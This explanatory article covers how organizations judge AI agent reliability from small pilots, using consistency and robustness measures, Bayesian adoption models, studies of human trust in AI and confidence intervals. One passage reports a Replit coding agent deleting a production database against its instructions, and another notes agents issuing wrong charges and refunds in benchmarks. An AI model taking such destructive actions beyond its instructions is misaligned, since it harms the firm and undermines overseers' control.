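# How organizations learn whether AI agents are reliable from small pilots

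## Agents, pilots and what reliability means

A pilot is a limited trial of a new system on real or realistic work, which an organization runs before deciding whether to adopt the system widely. Firms have long tested machinery, software and suppliers this way, and many now do the same with AI agents, which are computer systems that handle customer requests, process claims or repair software with little human help. A pilot usually covers a few dozen or a few hundred pieces of work, while the decision that follows may cover tens of thousands a year. The firm therefore has to judge from a small number of results how the agent will behave on new work. The quality of that judgment depends on statistics and on practical matters such as who picked the cases and how closely staff watched the agent.

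### What an agent is

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece. A chat assistant uses the same kind of model to answer a person's questions, and the person decides what to do with the answers. An agent takes the actions itself. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) describes agents as systems that combine a model with tools, memory and reasoning to carry out multi-step tasks on their own. An insurer's agent might open a claim, look up the policy, compare the repair bill with the cover, work out the payment and enter it in the claims system. If it gets the amount wrong, the insurer has already made a wrong payment, whereas a chat assistant's mistake does no damage until someone acts on it.

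In a pilot, a firm tests an agent configuration, which consists of the model, its instructions, its tools and its data connections. Changing any of these produces a configuration that the pilot did not test. One software team that Pan and colleagues interviewed kept old models running beside new ones because an upgrade could break a working agent. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents* (2026), a study of people who build agents for software engineering, lists instability after model updates among their six main difficulties.

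An agent can succeed at a piece of work once and fail at it the next time, even if its configuration hasn't changed. A case here means one piece of work, such as an insurance claim, and a run means one attempt by the agent at a case. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next fragment of text and normally picks one partly by chance. Engineers can make the model always take the most likely fragment by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, but some variation remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on how many other customers are active, and that the order in which the chips add up numbers affects the rounding. If two fragments are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can determine which one the model picks. The two runs may then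 take different steps, such as opening different documents or calling different tools.

A small test by Kryukov and Petrov (2026) illustrates the difference. They ran Claude Fable 5.1, a model from Anthropic, three times on each of 21 programming tasks. The model passed 58 of the 63 runs and solved 20 of the 21 tasks at least once. Three of the five failures were therefore on the one task it never solved, and the other two were on tasks it solved in another run.

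### From demonstration to full use

A firm usually first sees an agent in a demonstration, where a vendor or an internal team shows it working on a few cases they chose. At this stage the firm decides only whether a trial is worth the money. The survey by Pan and colleagues places the pilot between the demonstration and production, and defines it as deployment to a controlled group of users or environments for evaluation, phased rollout or safety. Production, or full use, means routine operation on all the work the agent is meant to handle.

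Before the pilot starts, the firm must decide which cases the agent will handle, what counts as a correct result, which records and systems the agent may change, and who will check its work. Governments have begun to advise on these choices. Under Singapore's framework for agents, as summarized in FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, organizations should choose suitable uses, limit the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data, set the points at which a person must give approval, and run baseline tests.

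Firms start cautiously. Pan and colleagues, who collected their data between April and November 2025, interviewed 20 teams with agents in production or in the last phase of a pilot. Several had begun with their own employees as users, since a colleague can catch an error before it reaches a customer. Six teams let the agent read data but not change anything, and three confined it to a copy of the live system. In the accompanying survey, 74% of the respondents who described their checks relied on people to verify the agent's output. Having a person check the work, before or after it takes effect, protects the firm during the trial. But unless somebody records what the agent produced before the correction, the pilot measures the agent and its reviewer together.

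The reviewer also misses some errors. One of the 20 teams ran an agent that helps clinicians get an insurer's approval for treatment. It looks up the coverage, reviews the medical necessity and identifies risks, always in that order. The team found out about mistakes late, through financial losses or delays in patients' approvals. A pilot that lasts a few weeks can end before those losses or delays show up.

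When the trial ends, the firm may fully deploy the agent, limit it to certain kinds of cases, extend the trial or drop the project. Many trials go no further, at least for a while. In Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), only 25% of respondents said their organization had moved at least 40% of its AI experiments into production. The firm also decides how much to leave to the agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of its tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest can be a useful assistant to someone who checks each result, yet unacceptable if its output is final.

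### Average success and reliability

Organizations usually summarize a pilot by its success rate, the share of cases that the agent completes correctly by a standard fixed in advance. Reliability is a broader idea. In engineering, it means the probability that a system performs its function without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University doubt that this definition carries over directly to agents. They argue that an agent may reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear what counts as a failure. People can also ask it for almost anything, so there is no fixed range of demands, and the software and data around it keep changing. These objections apply most to general-purpose agents and less to agents that handle one stream of work. An insurer, for example, can define a correctly handled claim, knows from its records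 what sort of claims come in, and can freeze the configuration for a time. For such a firm, reliability is how dependably the agent performs in the conditions of use, including how consistent it is and how severe its failures are.

Suppose two agents both handle 95% of claims correctly. The first fails on every claim with a handwritten invoice and on nothing else. The second fails with no pattern that anyone can find. The insurer can route claims with handwritten invoices to its staff and leave the rest to the first agent, but with the second it must either check every claim or accept the errors.

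Rabanser and colleagues propose four dimensions of reliability instead of a single probability. They drew these from aviation, nuclear power and other fields where failures can kill people.

An agent is consistent if it reaches the same result each time it handles the same case. Suppose an airline's service agent receives one refund request five times, under the same policy, and approves it three times and refuses it twice. Customers in identical positions would get different answers, and the airline would face some legal risk. The researchers score consistency by taking the share *p* of a task's runs that succeed, calculating (2*p* − 1)², and averaging over the tasks. An agent scores 1 on a task if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds in half the runs. Three successes in five give 0.04, and four in five give 0.36. Other measures compare the agent's actions, time and spending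 from run to run.

Robustness is how well an agent maintains its accuracy when conditions differ slightly from those of the original test. For example, an update to a flight database might move the price ahead of the departure time and change the date format. A robust agent would still find the departure time. The robustness score is the agent's accuracy under the changed conditions divided by its accuracy under the original ones, capped at 1. The researchers calculate separate scores for format changes, technical faults such as a tool timing out, and reworded instructions.

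An agent is predictable, in the researchers' sense, if users can tell from its stated confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Their example is a software team that blocks every code change in which a reviewing agent reports a bug with more than 85% confidence. If the agent is poorly calibrated, and its reports at 90% confidence are right only 55% of the time, the rule blocks dozens of sound changes. An agent can also be well calibrated on average but give nearly the same confidence to every answer, so that users can't sort good answers from bad. The researchers call the ability to sort them discrimination, and an insurer that wants to pass only the doubtful claims to its staff depends on it.

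Safety here means only how often the agent breaks a rule and how much harm follows when it does. Two agents that manage files may each complete 80% of their tasks, but if one sometimes puts a document in the wrong folder while the other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive, no manager would treat them as equals. A severe failure is one that does far more harm than an ordinary error, as when a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database against its instructions.

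### How reliable recent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents worked on two benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and pays refunds. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. In further rounds, the researchers reworded the instructions, altered the data formats or made tools fail with a probability of 20%. The agent rated its own confidence after each task, and another language model searched the records for broken rules.

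Accuracy improved much more than reliability. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which has the final results, accuracy ranges from 16.7% for the weakest agent to 80.0% for the best, and the overall reliability score ranges from 0.69 to 0.87. That score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. Newer models were clearly better calibrated and followed rules better. Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, did not improve on GAIA. Wrong charges and refunds, which are relevant to insurers, remained the most common violation on τ-bench.

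Part of the gap comes from the way the score works. The weakest agent, right on about one task in six, scored 0.92 for robustness and 0.80 for consistency of outcome, because repeated failure counts as consistency. Scores that start this high have little room to rise. That doesn't as easily explain why, on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. Results also differ by type of work. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a reliability score of 0.79 on one benchmark and 0.89 on the other, so a firm can't assume that a published score will hold for processing its own claims or invoices. The figures cover only models released by May 2026, which leaves out later ones such as Claude Fable 5.1, released in September.

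Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, in *New Paper*, an essay on an earlier version of the study, accept that a sufficiently accurate agent would also be reliable, since an agent that never errs is perfectly consistent. But they put the threshold for unsupervised, high-stakes work at 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. Below that level, the pattern and consequences of the errors still matter. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), a proposal for testing agents in finance, therefore keeps the measures separate instead of merging them into one grade, and has testers set minimum results before the first run.

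### An invented example: the insurer's pilot

A hypothetical insurer tries an agent on 200 claims, running it once on each. The insurer counts a claim as correct only if the agent handled it properly before any human correction.

| Kind of claim | Claims in the pilot | Handled correctly | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 160 | 158 | 98.8% |
| Medium | 30 | 26 | 86.7% |
| Hard | 10 | 6 | 60.0% |
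| All | 200 | 190 | 95.0% |

The agent made ten errors, none of them a severe failure such as paying a large false claim. Eight of the ten were on medium and hard claims, which made up only a fifth of the pilot. The overall rate of 95% therefore depends heavily on the task mix, the proportion of each kind of claim. The agent ran only once on each claim, so the insurer also cannot tell whether the agent would decide the same claim the same way twice.

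In full use, the agent would handle 50,000 claims a year. At the pilot's success rate, it would get about 2,500 of them wrong, which may or may not be better than the insurer's current staff would do. Before committing, the insurer wants to learn from the pilot how often the agent succeeds, how badly it can fail, and whether the result will hold in full use across a whole year of claims.

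## How a firm revises its beliefs and decides whether to adopt

Before the pilot starts, the insurer has some idea of how good the agent is from the demonstration, software it has tried before and what it knows about its own claims. The 200 results should change that idea, and how far depends on how much the insurer knew beforehand. Bayesian statistics gives a rule for calculating the change. Since the 1980s, economists have used the same rule to work out when a firm should adopt a new technology, drop it or keep testing it.

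### Updating a belief about the success rate

A Bayesian describes a firm's belief about the success rate *p* with a probability distribution, which gives the probability that *p* lies in any range, such as between 90% and 95%. This distribution is called the prior before the firm sees the data and the posterior afterwards. The usual choice for a rate is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b). One can treat the firm's earlier knowledge as *a* imagined successes and *b* imagined failures. The larger their sum, the more firmly the firm holds its belief.

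If the agent's success rate is *p*, the probability of seeing *s* successes and *f* failures is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ᶠ. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this probability, which adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + f). The firm is adding the real successes and failures to the imagined ones in its prior.

Suppose two insurers run the same pilot, in which the agent handles 190 claims correctly and 10 incorrectly. Both expected a success rate of 80%. One is open-minded and gives that expectation as much weight as ten observed claims. The other is sceptical after years of testing similar products and gives it as much weight as a hundred. Adoption is worthwhile only if the true success rate is above 92%.

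| | Open-minded insurer | Sceptical insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | Beta(8, 2) | Beta(80, 20) |
| Probability of a rate above 92%, before the pilot | 16% | about 0.01% |
| Posterior | Beta(198, 12) | Beta(270, 30) |
| Posterior mean | 94.3% | 90.0% |
| Probability of a rate above 92%, after the pilot | 91% | 12% |

The posterior mean is a weighted average of the expected 80% and the observed 95%. The observed rate has a weight of 200/210 for the open-minded insurer and 200/300 for the sceptical one. To reach a mean of 92%, the sceptical insurer would need 400 claims at the observed rate, while the open-minded one would need 40. Neither has made a mistake, and their estimates would converge with enough data. After 5,000 claims at 95%, their means would be 94.7% for the sceptical insurer and 95.0% for the open-minded one.

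The calculation assumes that every claim has the same, independent chance of success and that the pilot claims resemble those in full use. If staff picked easy claims for the pilot, the formula would still give a precise estimate, but it would be of the agent's reliability on easy claims rather than on those in full use.

### Adopting, rejecting or waiting

The figure of 92% might arise if a correctly handled claim saves $8 of staff time and a wrong one costs $92. The expected gain per claim is then 100*p* − 92 dollars. Because this gain is linear in *p*, an insurer that cares only about expected profit can decide from the posterior mean. The open-minded insurer expects to gain $2.29 a claim, or about $114,000 on a year's 50,000 claims, while the sceptical one expects to lose $100,000 over the year.

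Either insurer could also put off the decision and collect more evidence. Jensen (1982), in *Adoption and diffusion of an innovation of uncertain profitability*, wrote the model on which later work about this choice builds. Hoppe (2002) sets it out in a survey, *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*. A firm faces a technology that either pays or does not, and starts with a probability *g* that it pays. At each date it receives a free report, which is favourable with probability θ₁ if the technology pays and with a lower probability θ₀ if it does not. After *n* reports, *k* of them favourable, the odds that the technology pays are

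g/(1 − g) × (θ₁/θ₀)ᵏ × ((1 − θ₁)/(1 − θ₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

For example, an insurer might think it equally likely that its agent is right on 95% of claims or on 89%. After 19 correct claims out of 20, it should be 61% sure that the agent's accuracy is 95%. After 190 out of 200, it should be 99% sure.

Jensen proved that such a firm needs only one cut-off. It adopts the technology on the first date its confidence reaches the cut-off, and waits until then. Since reports cost nothing, the firm never has a reason to give up, and it eventually adopts any technology that is profitable.

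Pilots cost money because someone has to select the claims, connect the systems and check the results. McCardle (1985), in *Information Acquisition and the Adoption of New Technology*, found that a firm that has to pay for information should adopt when its estimate of the benefit rises above an upper threshold, reject when the estimate falls below a lower one, and pay for more information in between.

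The two thresholds move towards each other as evidence accumulates, and they meet at the cost of adoption. Early on, a single report can shift the estimate a lot, so even a firm some distance from break-even may change its mind. Once a belief rests on *n* real or imagined reports, the next one moves the mean by less than 1/(n + 1). Unless the estimate is then very close to the cost of adoption, the firm stops buying reports, because no number it can afford is likely to reverse the decision.

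*Risk Aversion, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption* (Smith and Ulu, 2017) works through an example in which the technology is worth *p* − 0.5 and each report costs 0.01. A firm whose belief rests on ten reports keeps testing only while the expected benefit is between about −0.03 and 0.03. One firm starts with a Beta(2.25, 1.75) prior, which gives an expected benefit of about 0.06, and rejects the technology after six reports, four of them unfavourable. A strongly risk-averse firm with the same prior rejects it after a single unfavourable report.

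Ulu and Smith (2009), in *Uncertainty, Information Acquisition, and Technology Adoption*, had earlier generalized McCardle's model to beliefs of any shape. With *k* periods left, the value of the firm's position is

vₖ(π) = max { 0, E[θ] − K, −c + δE[vₖ₋₁(π′)] }, with v₀(π) = 0

Here θ is the total benefit of the technology and π is the firm's current belief about it. The three terms in the braces are the values of the firm's three options. If it rejects the technology, it gets nothing. If it adopts, it gets the expected benefit minus the adoption cost *K*. If it waits, it pays *c* for a report, updates its belief from π to π′ by Bayes' rule and faces the same choice again with one period fewer. The expectation in the last term is over the reports it might receive, and the factor δ, at most 1, discounts later payoffs. The firm can solve the problem backwards from the last period, where an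 undecided firm gets nothing.

To estimate what waiting is worth to the two insurers, suppose each can repeat the 200-claim pilot once, and count only one year's savings. The sceptical insurer would switch to adoption only if the agent got at least 191 of the new claims right, which has a probability of about 1.6% under its posterior. The second pilot would add about $315 to its expected profit. The open-minded insurer would decide against adoption only if the agent made 21 or more errors, which has a probability of 3.6%, and the second pilot would be worth about $1,000 to it. If another pilot costs more than $1,000, the open-minded insurer should adopt the agent now and the sceptical insurer should drop it, although they have seen the same evidence.

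### Mistakes, and the value of a better version

A firm that follows the best possible policy still makes mistakes, because it stops testing while it is uncertain. In one of Ulu and Smith's examples, a technology's benefit lies between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely at the start, and adoption costs 0.5. The firm can buy up to three rounds of five reports at 0.018 a round, and the chance that a report is favourable equals the benefit. After the first round, the firm should reject the technology if at most one report is favourable, buy another round if two are, and adopt the technology if three or more are.

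A technology worth 0.4 doesn't cover its cost, but 32% of the time it gets at least three favourable reports out of five and the firm adopts it. A technology worth 0.6 does cover its cost, but 9% of the time it gets at most one favourable report and the firm turns it down. More testing would prevent some of these errors, but it would cost more than it saved.

Ulu and Smith point out that a better technology can leave the firm worse off. The firm quickly recognizes a hopeless product and drops it, but a product that falls just short of break-even takes longer to judge, and the firm is more likely to adopt it by mistake. For the insurer, an agent that is right on 91% of claims may do more damage than one that is right on 70%.

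All this assumes that the technology stays the same while the firm tests it. If newer versions keep arriving, a firm that waits may also get a better product. Ulu and Smith show that better prospects for future versions widen the range of beliefs at which the firm should wait. If better agents also tend to improve faster, a favourable result for the present version can move a firm from adopting to waiting.

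Hoppe describes several models in which firms tend to delay adoption. In one, by Balcer and Lippman, the announcement of a discovery can by itself delay adoption of a product whose value everyone knows. Such waiting may have contributed to the slow spread of the basic oxygen furnace, a breakthrough in steelmaking. Engineers developed it in 1949, but the first major American producer did not adopt it until 1964, and by 1968 it accounted for only 12.2% of the country's steel capacity. Firms may also wait to see how an early adopter fares, which delays adoption even when the technology is not changing.

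### Why rejection is harder to correct

In Ulu and Smith's model, a firm that rejects a technology stops gathering information about it. A firm that adopts the technology keeps seeing results, if someone still checks them. A mistaken rejection therefore tends to last longer than a mistaken adoption.

Suppose many insurers each test an agent on 20 claims and adopt it if it gets at least 19 right. If the agent's true rate is 95%, 26% of the insurers turn it down through bad luck, and they see nothing afterwards that would correct the mistake. If the true rate is 89%, 34% of them adopt it. But those insurers would find about 110 errors in the first 1,000 claims, more than the 80 they can tolerate, and could then withdraw it.

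In the models in *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (Denrell and March, 2001), learners who repeat what went well and avoid what went badly become biased against new and risky options, even though they respond sensibly to their own experience. The paper calls this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. The effect is probably weaker for AI agents than for most technologies, because each new AI model gives a firm a reason to reconsider.

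Some caution is nevertheless rational. Rasmusen (1992), in *Managerial Conservatism and Rational Information Acquisition*, considers a manager who knows the value of the firm's current method, θ₀, and has an estimate *y* of the value of a new one. The estimate contains random error, which is as likely to be positive as negative. New methods have an average value m, lower than θ₀. If a new method looks unusually good, part of the reason is probably a lucky error, so its true value is likely to lie closer to the average than the estimate does. With normally distributed values and errors, the manager should adopt only if the estimate exceeds

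y* = θ₀ + (σᵤ²/σₑ²)(θ₀ − m)

where σᵤ is the standard deviation of the error and σₑ that of the true values of new methods. Suppose the current method is worth 100, new ones average 90, and both standard deviations are 15. A new method must then look as if it were worth 110. With a more accurate test (σᵤ = 5) the threshold falls to about 101, and with a very poor one (σᵤ = 40) it rises to 171.

The sceptical insurer behaves in the same way. It breaks even if the agent gets 92% of claims right, but given its prior, it should adopt after a 200-claim pilot only if the agent gets at least 196 right (98%), which may look like prejudice to an outsider.

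Rasmusen's argument depends on two conditions that matter for agents. First, the firm must know how well its current method works. An insurer that has never measured its own staff's errors by the standard it applies to the agent can't claim this advantage for its current method. Second, the decision must be hard to reverse. If a firm can quickly find out the value of a new method and go back, Rasmusen accepts that it may do better to lean toward the new method and adopt it partly in order to learn.

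### How people actually revise their beliefs

People who run pilots seldom write down a prior, but experimenters can ask for one. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked 240 American adults to work with a simulated AI assistant on three tasks, with ten trials per task. The researchers scripted the assistant to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. After every trial, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Before each task, they also said how one success or one failure would change their estimate. From these answers the researchers estimated how firm each person's prior was and calculated how much that person should revise it under the beta-binomial rule.

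People revised their beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as the rule prescribed. The estimated ratio of actual to prescribed revision was 0.52, and between 0.47 and 0.49 under other assumptions. People also carried beliefs from one task to the next, although the assistant's accuracy on one task did not predict its accuracy on the others. Someone who ended a task with a belief ten points higher started the next about three points higher.

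The average of one half obscures how unevenly people updated. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzes the same 7,200 trials and reports that people did not change their stated belief in 67.3% of them. Among the answers that did change, the ratio was 0.949, close to the full Bayesian update. That figure leaves out every trial in which people should have changed their belief and did not, so it doesn't prove that people are good Bayesians whenever they pay attention. In some of the trials with no stated change, people may also have changed their belief slightly and not bothered to report it. The risk in a pilot is that staff see dozens of results without revising their opinion, then revise it sharply after one.

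Those participants learned the truth after every trial, but staff in a pilot often don't. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who got such feedback adjusted their reliance to the quality of the model's advice. Without feedback, models in the final trials changed participants' minds in 89% of cases when participants had little confidence in their own answer, and in 44% when they were confident. Even with feedback, an unhelpful model still persuaded unconfident participants in 61% of cases.

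Studies of farmers test how people learn when their income depends on it. Foster and Rosenzweig (1995), in *Learning by Doing and Learning from Others*, followed Indian farm households during the Green Revolution, when high-yielding seeds became available. At first, farmers did not know how best to manage the seeds, which held back adoption. Their profits from the seeds rose with experience, which fits the Bayesian account quite well.

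*Learning Through Noticing* (Hanna, Mullainathan and Schwartzstein, 2014) found a limit to such learning among seaweed farmers in Indonesia. The farmers grow seaweed from cuttings, and the size of the cutting affects the yield, but most of them paid no attention to size despite years of experience. The researchers tested different sizes on the farmers' own plots. The farmers took part and had access to the results, but they changed their methods only after the researchers gave them a summary that pointed out the relationship between size and yield. An insurer could fail in the same way. If its staff mark the agent's decision on each claim as right or wrong but do not record which claims had a handwritten invoice, they will not learn that the agent fails on handwriting, however many claims they check.

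### Reactions to visible errors

Slow updating seems to conflict with the finding that people abandon algorithms too quickly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), people chose between a statistical model's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore mistakes, were less willing to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human.

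Later evidence is more mixed. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 people an AI tool that drew ten diagrams and got one, three or five of them wrong. Participants then bid to use the tool on new diagrams, earning 50 cents for each success. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. An attempt is worth 45 cents at a 90% success rate and 25 cents at 50%, so the tool's record would justify a fall of 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. The comparison is rough, since participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted their own skill, but it suggests that they underreacted to the additional errors.

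*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on AI recommendations, studied how people respond after the AI appears to make an obvious mistake, meaning that it contradicts something they are almost sure of and they barely change their belief. Participants revised their belief on the next task in 10.7% of cases after such an apparent mistake, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of this difference came from who the participants were and which tasks they faced. After controlling for these, the drop was only 0.7 percentage points and could easily be due to chance, although there was still a small effect on how far people moved towards the AI's advice.

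### From one task to others

The same success rate can lead to different decisions depending on which tasks the agent failed. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalize. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers steered the survey towards pairs that did. They then trained a program to predict the revisions, and the average predicted chance of one was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one.

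The researchers used these predicted beliefs to estimate how well eight language models would do if people used them only where they expected success. GPT-4 scored highest when users needed just over 50% confidence but lowest when they required 99%, at 0.379 against 0.392 for Alpaca, a far smaller model. GPT-4 answered more questions correctly, but its good answers also led people to trust it on questions that it got wrong. The gap is small and the models date from 2023 or earlier, so the ranking matters less than the reason for it. A firm can end up worse off after replacing a weak agent with a better one if it then trusts the new agent with tasks it can't do reliably.

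Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, attribute such errors to what they call human projection, the assumption that what is hard for a person is hard for an AI. They gave 414 school mathematics problems to people and to the August 2023 version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT got 82% right and people 67%, and the problems that people found hard were no harder for ChatGPT. Even so, the 911 participants who predicted ChatGPT's results expected it to do worse on those problems. They lowered their expectations more when it failed an easy problem than when it failed a hard one, and raised them more when it solved a hard problem than when it solved an easy one.

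The projection also affected decisions. In another experiment, participants made 60 choices between a person and an AI and saw the result each time. The AI succeeded on 66% of both easy and hard problems, while people succeeded on 78% of easy ones and 23% of hard ones, so the best plan was to give the AI only the hard problems. When the AI had a name and a human manner, 55% of participants found this plan and 34% ended up giving the AI every problem. When the researchers presented it as a black box, 73% found the plan and 15% gave it every problem. The groups were small, with 59 and 58 people. An earlier study, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), similarly found that people expected an AI's different abilities to rise and fall together, even after seeing evidence that they did not.

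Mistakes on easy tasks may put people off using a tool, but this is less certain. In a field experiment with a parenting chatbot, Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents useless answers, some of which missed the question in a way no sensible person would. Of the parents who saw these stranger answers, 39% later chose a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the others. Anthis and colleagues expected the same pattern with their diagrams but did not find it. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. Errors on easy diagrams did reduce what participants expected to gain from AI in general, so opinions may shift more readily than spending.

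The insurer would earn less if it treated adoption as an all-or-nothing decision. At the success rates in its pilot and the costs assumed above, giving the agent all 50,000 claims would bring in $150,000 a year. Giving it only the 40,000 simple ones, on which it was right 98.8% of the time, would bring in $270,000.

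## How precisely a small pilot measures a success rate

The insurer's agent handled 190 of 200 claims correctly. Many pilots do not test a fair sample of the year's work. Even if this one did, the agent's true success rate could differ from the observed 95%, because another 200 claims would probably have produced a different number of errors. The insurer can calculate the likely size of this difference for ordinary errors, but a severe failure that occurs once in several thousand claims would probably not appear in the pilot.

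### A confidence interval for the success rate

If the agent's true success rate is *p* and the results on *n* claims are independent, the observed rate varies between pilots with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n), called the standard error. With a true success rate of 95% and 200 claims, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. The observed rate is within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95% of pilots.

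A confidence interval turns this reasoning around. It contains every true rate that lies close enough to the observed one to be a plausible explanation for it. The quickest method takes the standard error at the observed rate and goes 1.96 times that distance in each direction, which gives 92.0% to 98.0%. But the standard error depends on the unknown true rate. It is 2.0 points if the agent is right on 91% of claims and only 1.2 points if it is right on 97%. The Wilson interval takes this into account by testing each possible rate with its own standard error. Its limits are

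[p̂ + z²/2n ± z√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where p̂ is the observed rate and z is 1.96. For 190 correct claims out of 200, the interval runs from 91.0% to 97.3%.

The quick method fails when every result is the same, because it gives an interval of zero width. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) used Wilson's method for such a case. Two reviewers each confirmed all 60 machine-made labels in a sample, and the interval for the true rate was 94% to 100%.

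The 95% means that if many insurers ran fair pilots and calculated their intervals this way, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. The insurer would need a prior to state the probability that this agent's rate lies in a certain range.

At 50,000 claims a year, the interval corresponds to between about 1,400 and 4,500 errors. The insurer breaks even at 4,000 errors, so the pilot does not rule out a loss. An 800-claim pilot with the same success rate would have given an interval of 93.3% to 96.3%, entirely above the break-even rate of 92%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many claims.

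The results for each kind of claim are less precise. The agent got 6 of the 10 hard claims right, and the interval for its true rate on them runs from 31% to 83%. For the medium claims, the interval is 70% to 95%. The simple claims have an interval of 95.6% to 99.7%, the only one that lies entirely above 92%. The case for giving the agent only simple claims is therefore stronger than the case for giving it all of them. To learn more about the hard claims, the insurer would have to include more of them than a random sample contains.

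### Why repeated runs are no substitute for new cases

Someone has to work out the correct decision on every claim in a pilot. To save effort, the insurer might run the agent ten times on each of only 20 claims. The 200 results would contain much less information about the year's claims than results from 200 different claims. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive a formula for this loss of information in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

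Each claim has its own success probability ρ, the share of runs that the agent would get right if it handled that claim over and over. Across all claims, these probabilities have a mean μ, which is the success rate the insurer wants to know, and a variance τ². The insurer draws *M* claims at random and runs the agent *N* times on each. The derivation takes three steps:

1. On a single claim, the observed share of successful runs varies around ρ by chance, with variance ρ(1 − ρ)/N.
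2. The probability ρ also varies from claim to claim, with variance τ². The chance error in the first step averages zero whatever ρ is, so the two sources of variation are uncorrelated and their variances add up. For a randomly drawn claim, the observed share has variance τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N, where E stands for the average over all claims.
3. The average of *M* independently drawn claims has a variance *M* times smaller.

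The variance of the measured success rate is therefore

(τ² + E[ρ(1 − ρ)]/N) / M

More runs reduce only the second term, while more claims reduce both.

At a success rate of 95%, a single result has a variance of 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475. Suppose 0.02 of this is variance between claims and the remaining 0.0275 is variance within them. An agent would have roughly these values if it always failed on 2% of claims and succeeded 97% of the time on the others.

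| Claims | Runs per claim | Total runs | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 3.4 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 3.2 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 1.1 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.5 |

An analyst who treated 200 runs on 20 claims as 200 separate claims would report a standard error of 1.5 points instead of 3.4. Milletarì and Kundu made the same comparison on simulated data, using 20 runs of each of 20 tasks, with the tasks' success probabilities drawn evenly from 0 to 1. The correct standard error was 7.3 points, but treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5.

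Li and colleagues tested 18 models on 507 simulated business tasks, 20 times each, and checked whether the agent had left the company's records in the right state. On the 100 tasks in which the agent worked for a car insurer, Claude Opus 5 passed 65.8% of its 2,000 runs, with a standard error of 4.2 points. Running each task once would have given a standard error of about 4.7 points. The other 1,900 runs reduced it by only about half a point, because most of the variation was between tasks.

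Repeating a claim is as informative as running a new one only if every claim has the same success probability, which would make τ² zero. A pilot needs to run each claim at least twice to check this. When a claim is run twice, one run succeeds and the other fails with probability 2ρ(1 − ρ), so half the share of claims with mixed results estimates the variance within claims. With the values above, the insurer should expect mixed results on about 11 of its 200 claims.

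Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, had already split the variance this way for tests of language models. He recommends repeating questions only until the variance within them is small compared with the variance between them. If success probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, running each question twice instead of once cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts the variance by half. More runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

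### Claims that come in groups

Even 200 different claims may contain less information than 200 independent ones. Ten claims from the same repair shop may all have the same invoice layout, and an agent that misreads one of them will probably misread the others. Statisticians call such a group a cluster. They measure how similar its results are by the correlation *r* between any two of them, which is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same.

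In clusters of *m* claims, each result is correlated with *m* − 1 others, so the variance of the average is 1 + (*m* − 1)*r* times what it would be for independent claims. If the insurer's 200 claims came from 20 shops, ten from each, and the correlation *r* was 0.2, this factor would be 2.8. The pilot would then be only as precise as one with 200/2.8, or about 71, independent claims. The confidence interval would widen to between 87% and 98%, or about 900 to 6,400 errors a year.

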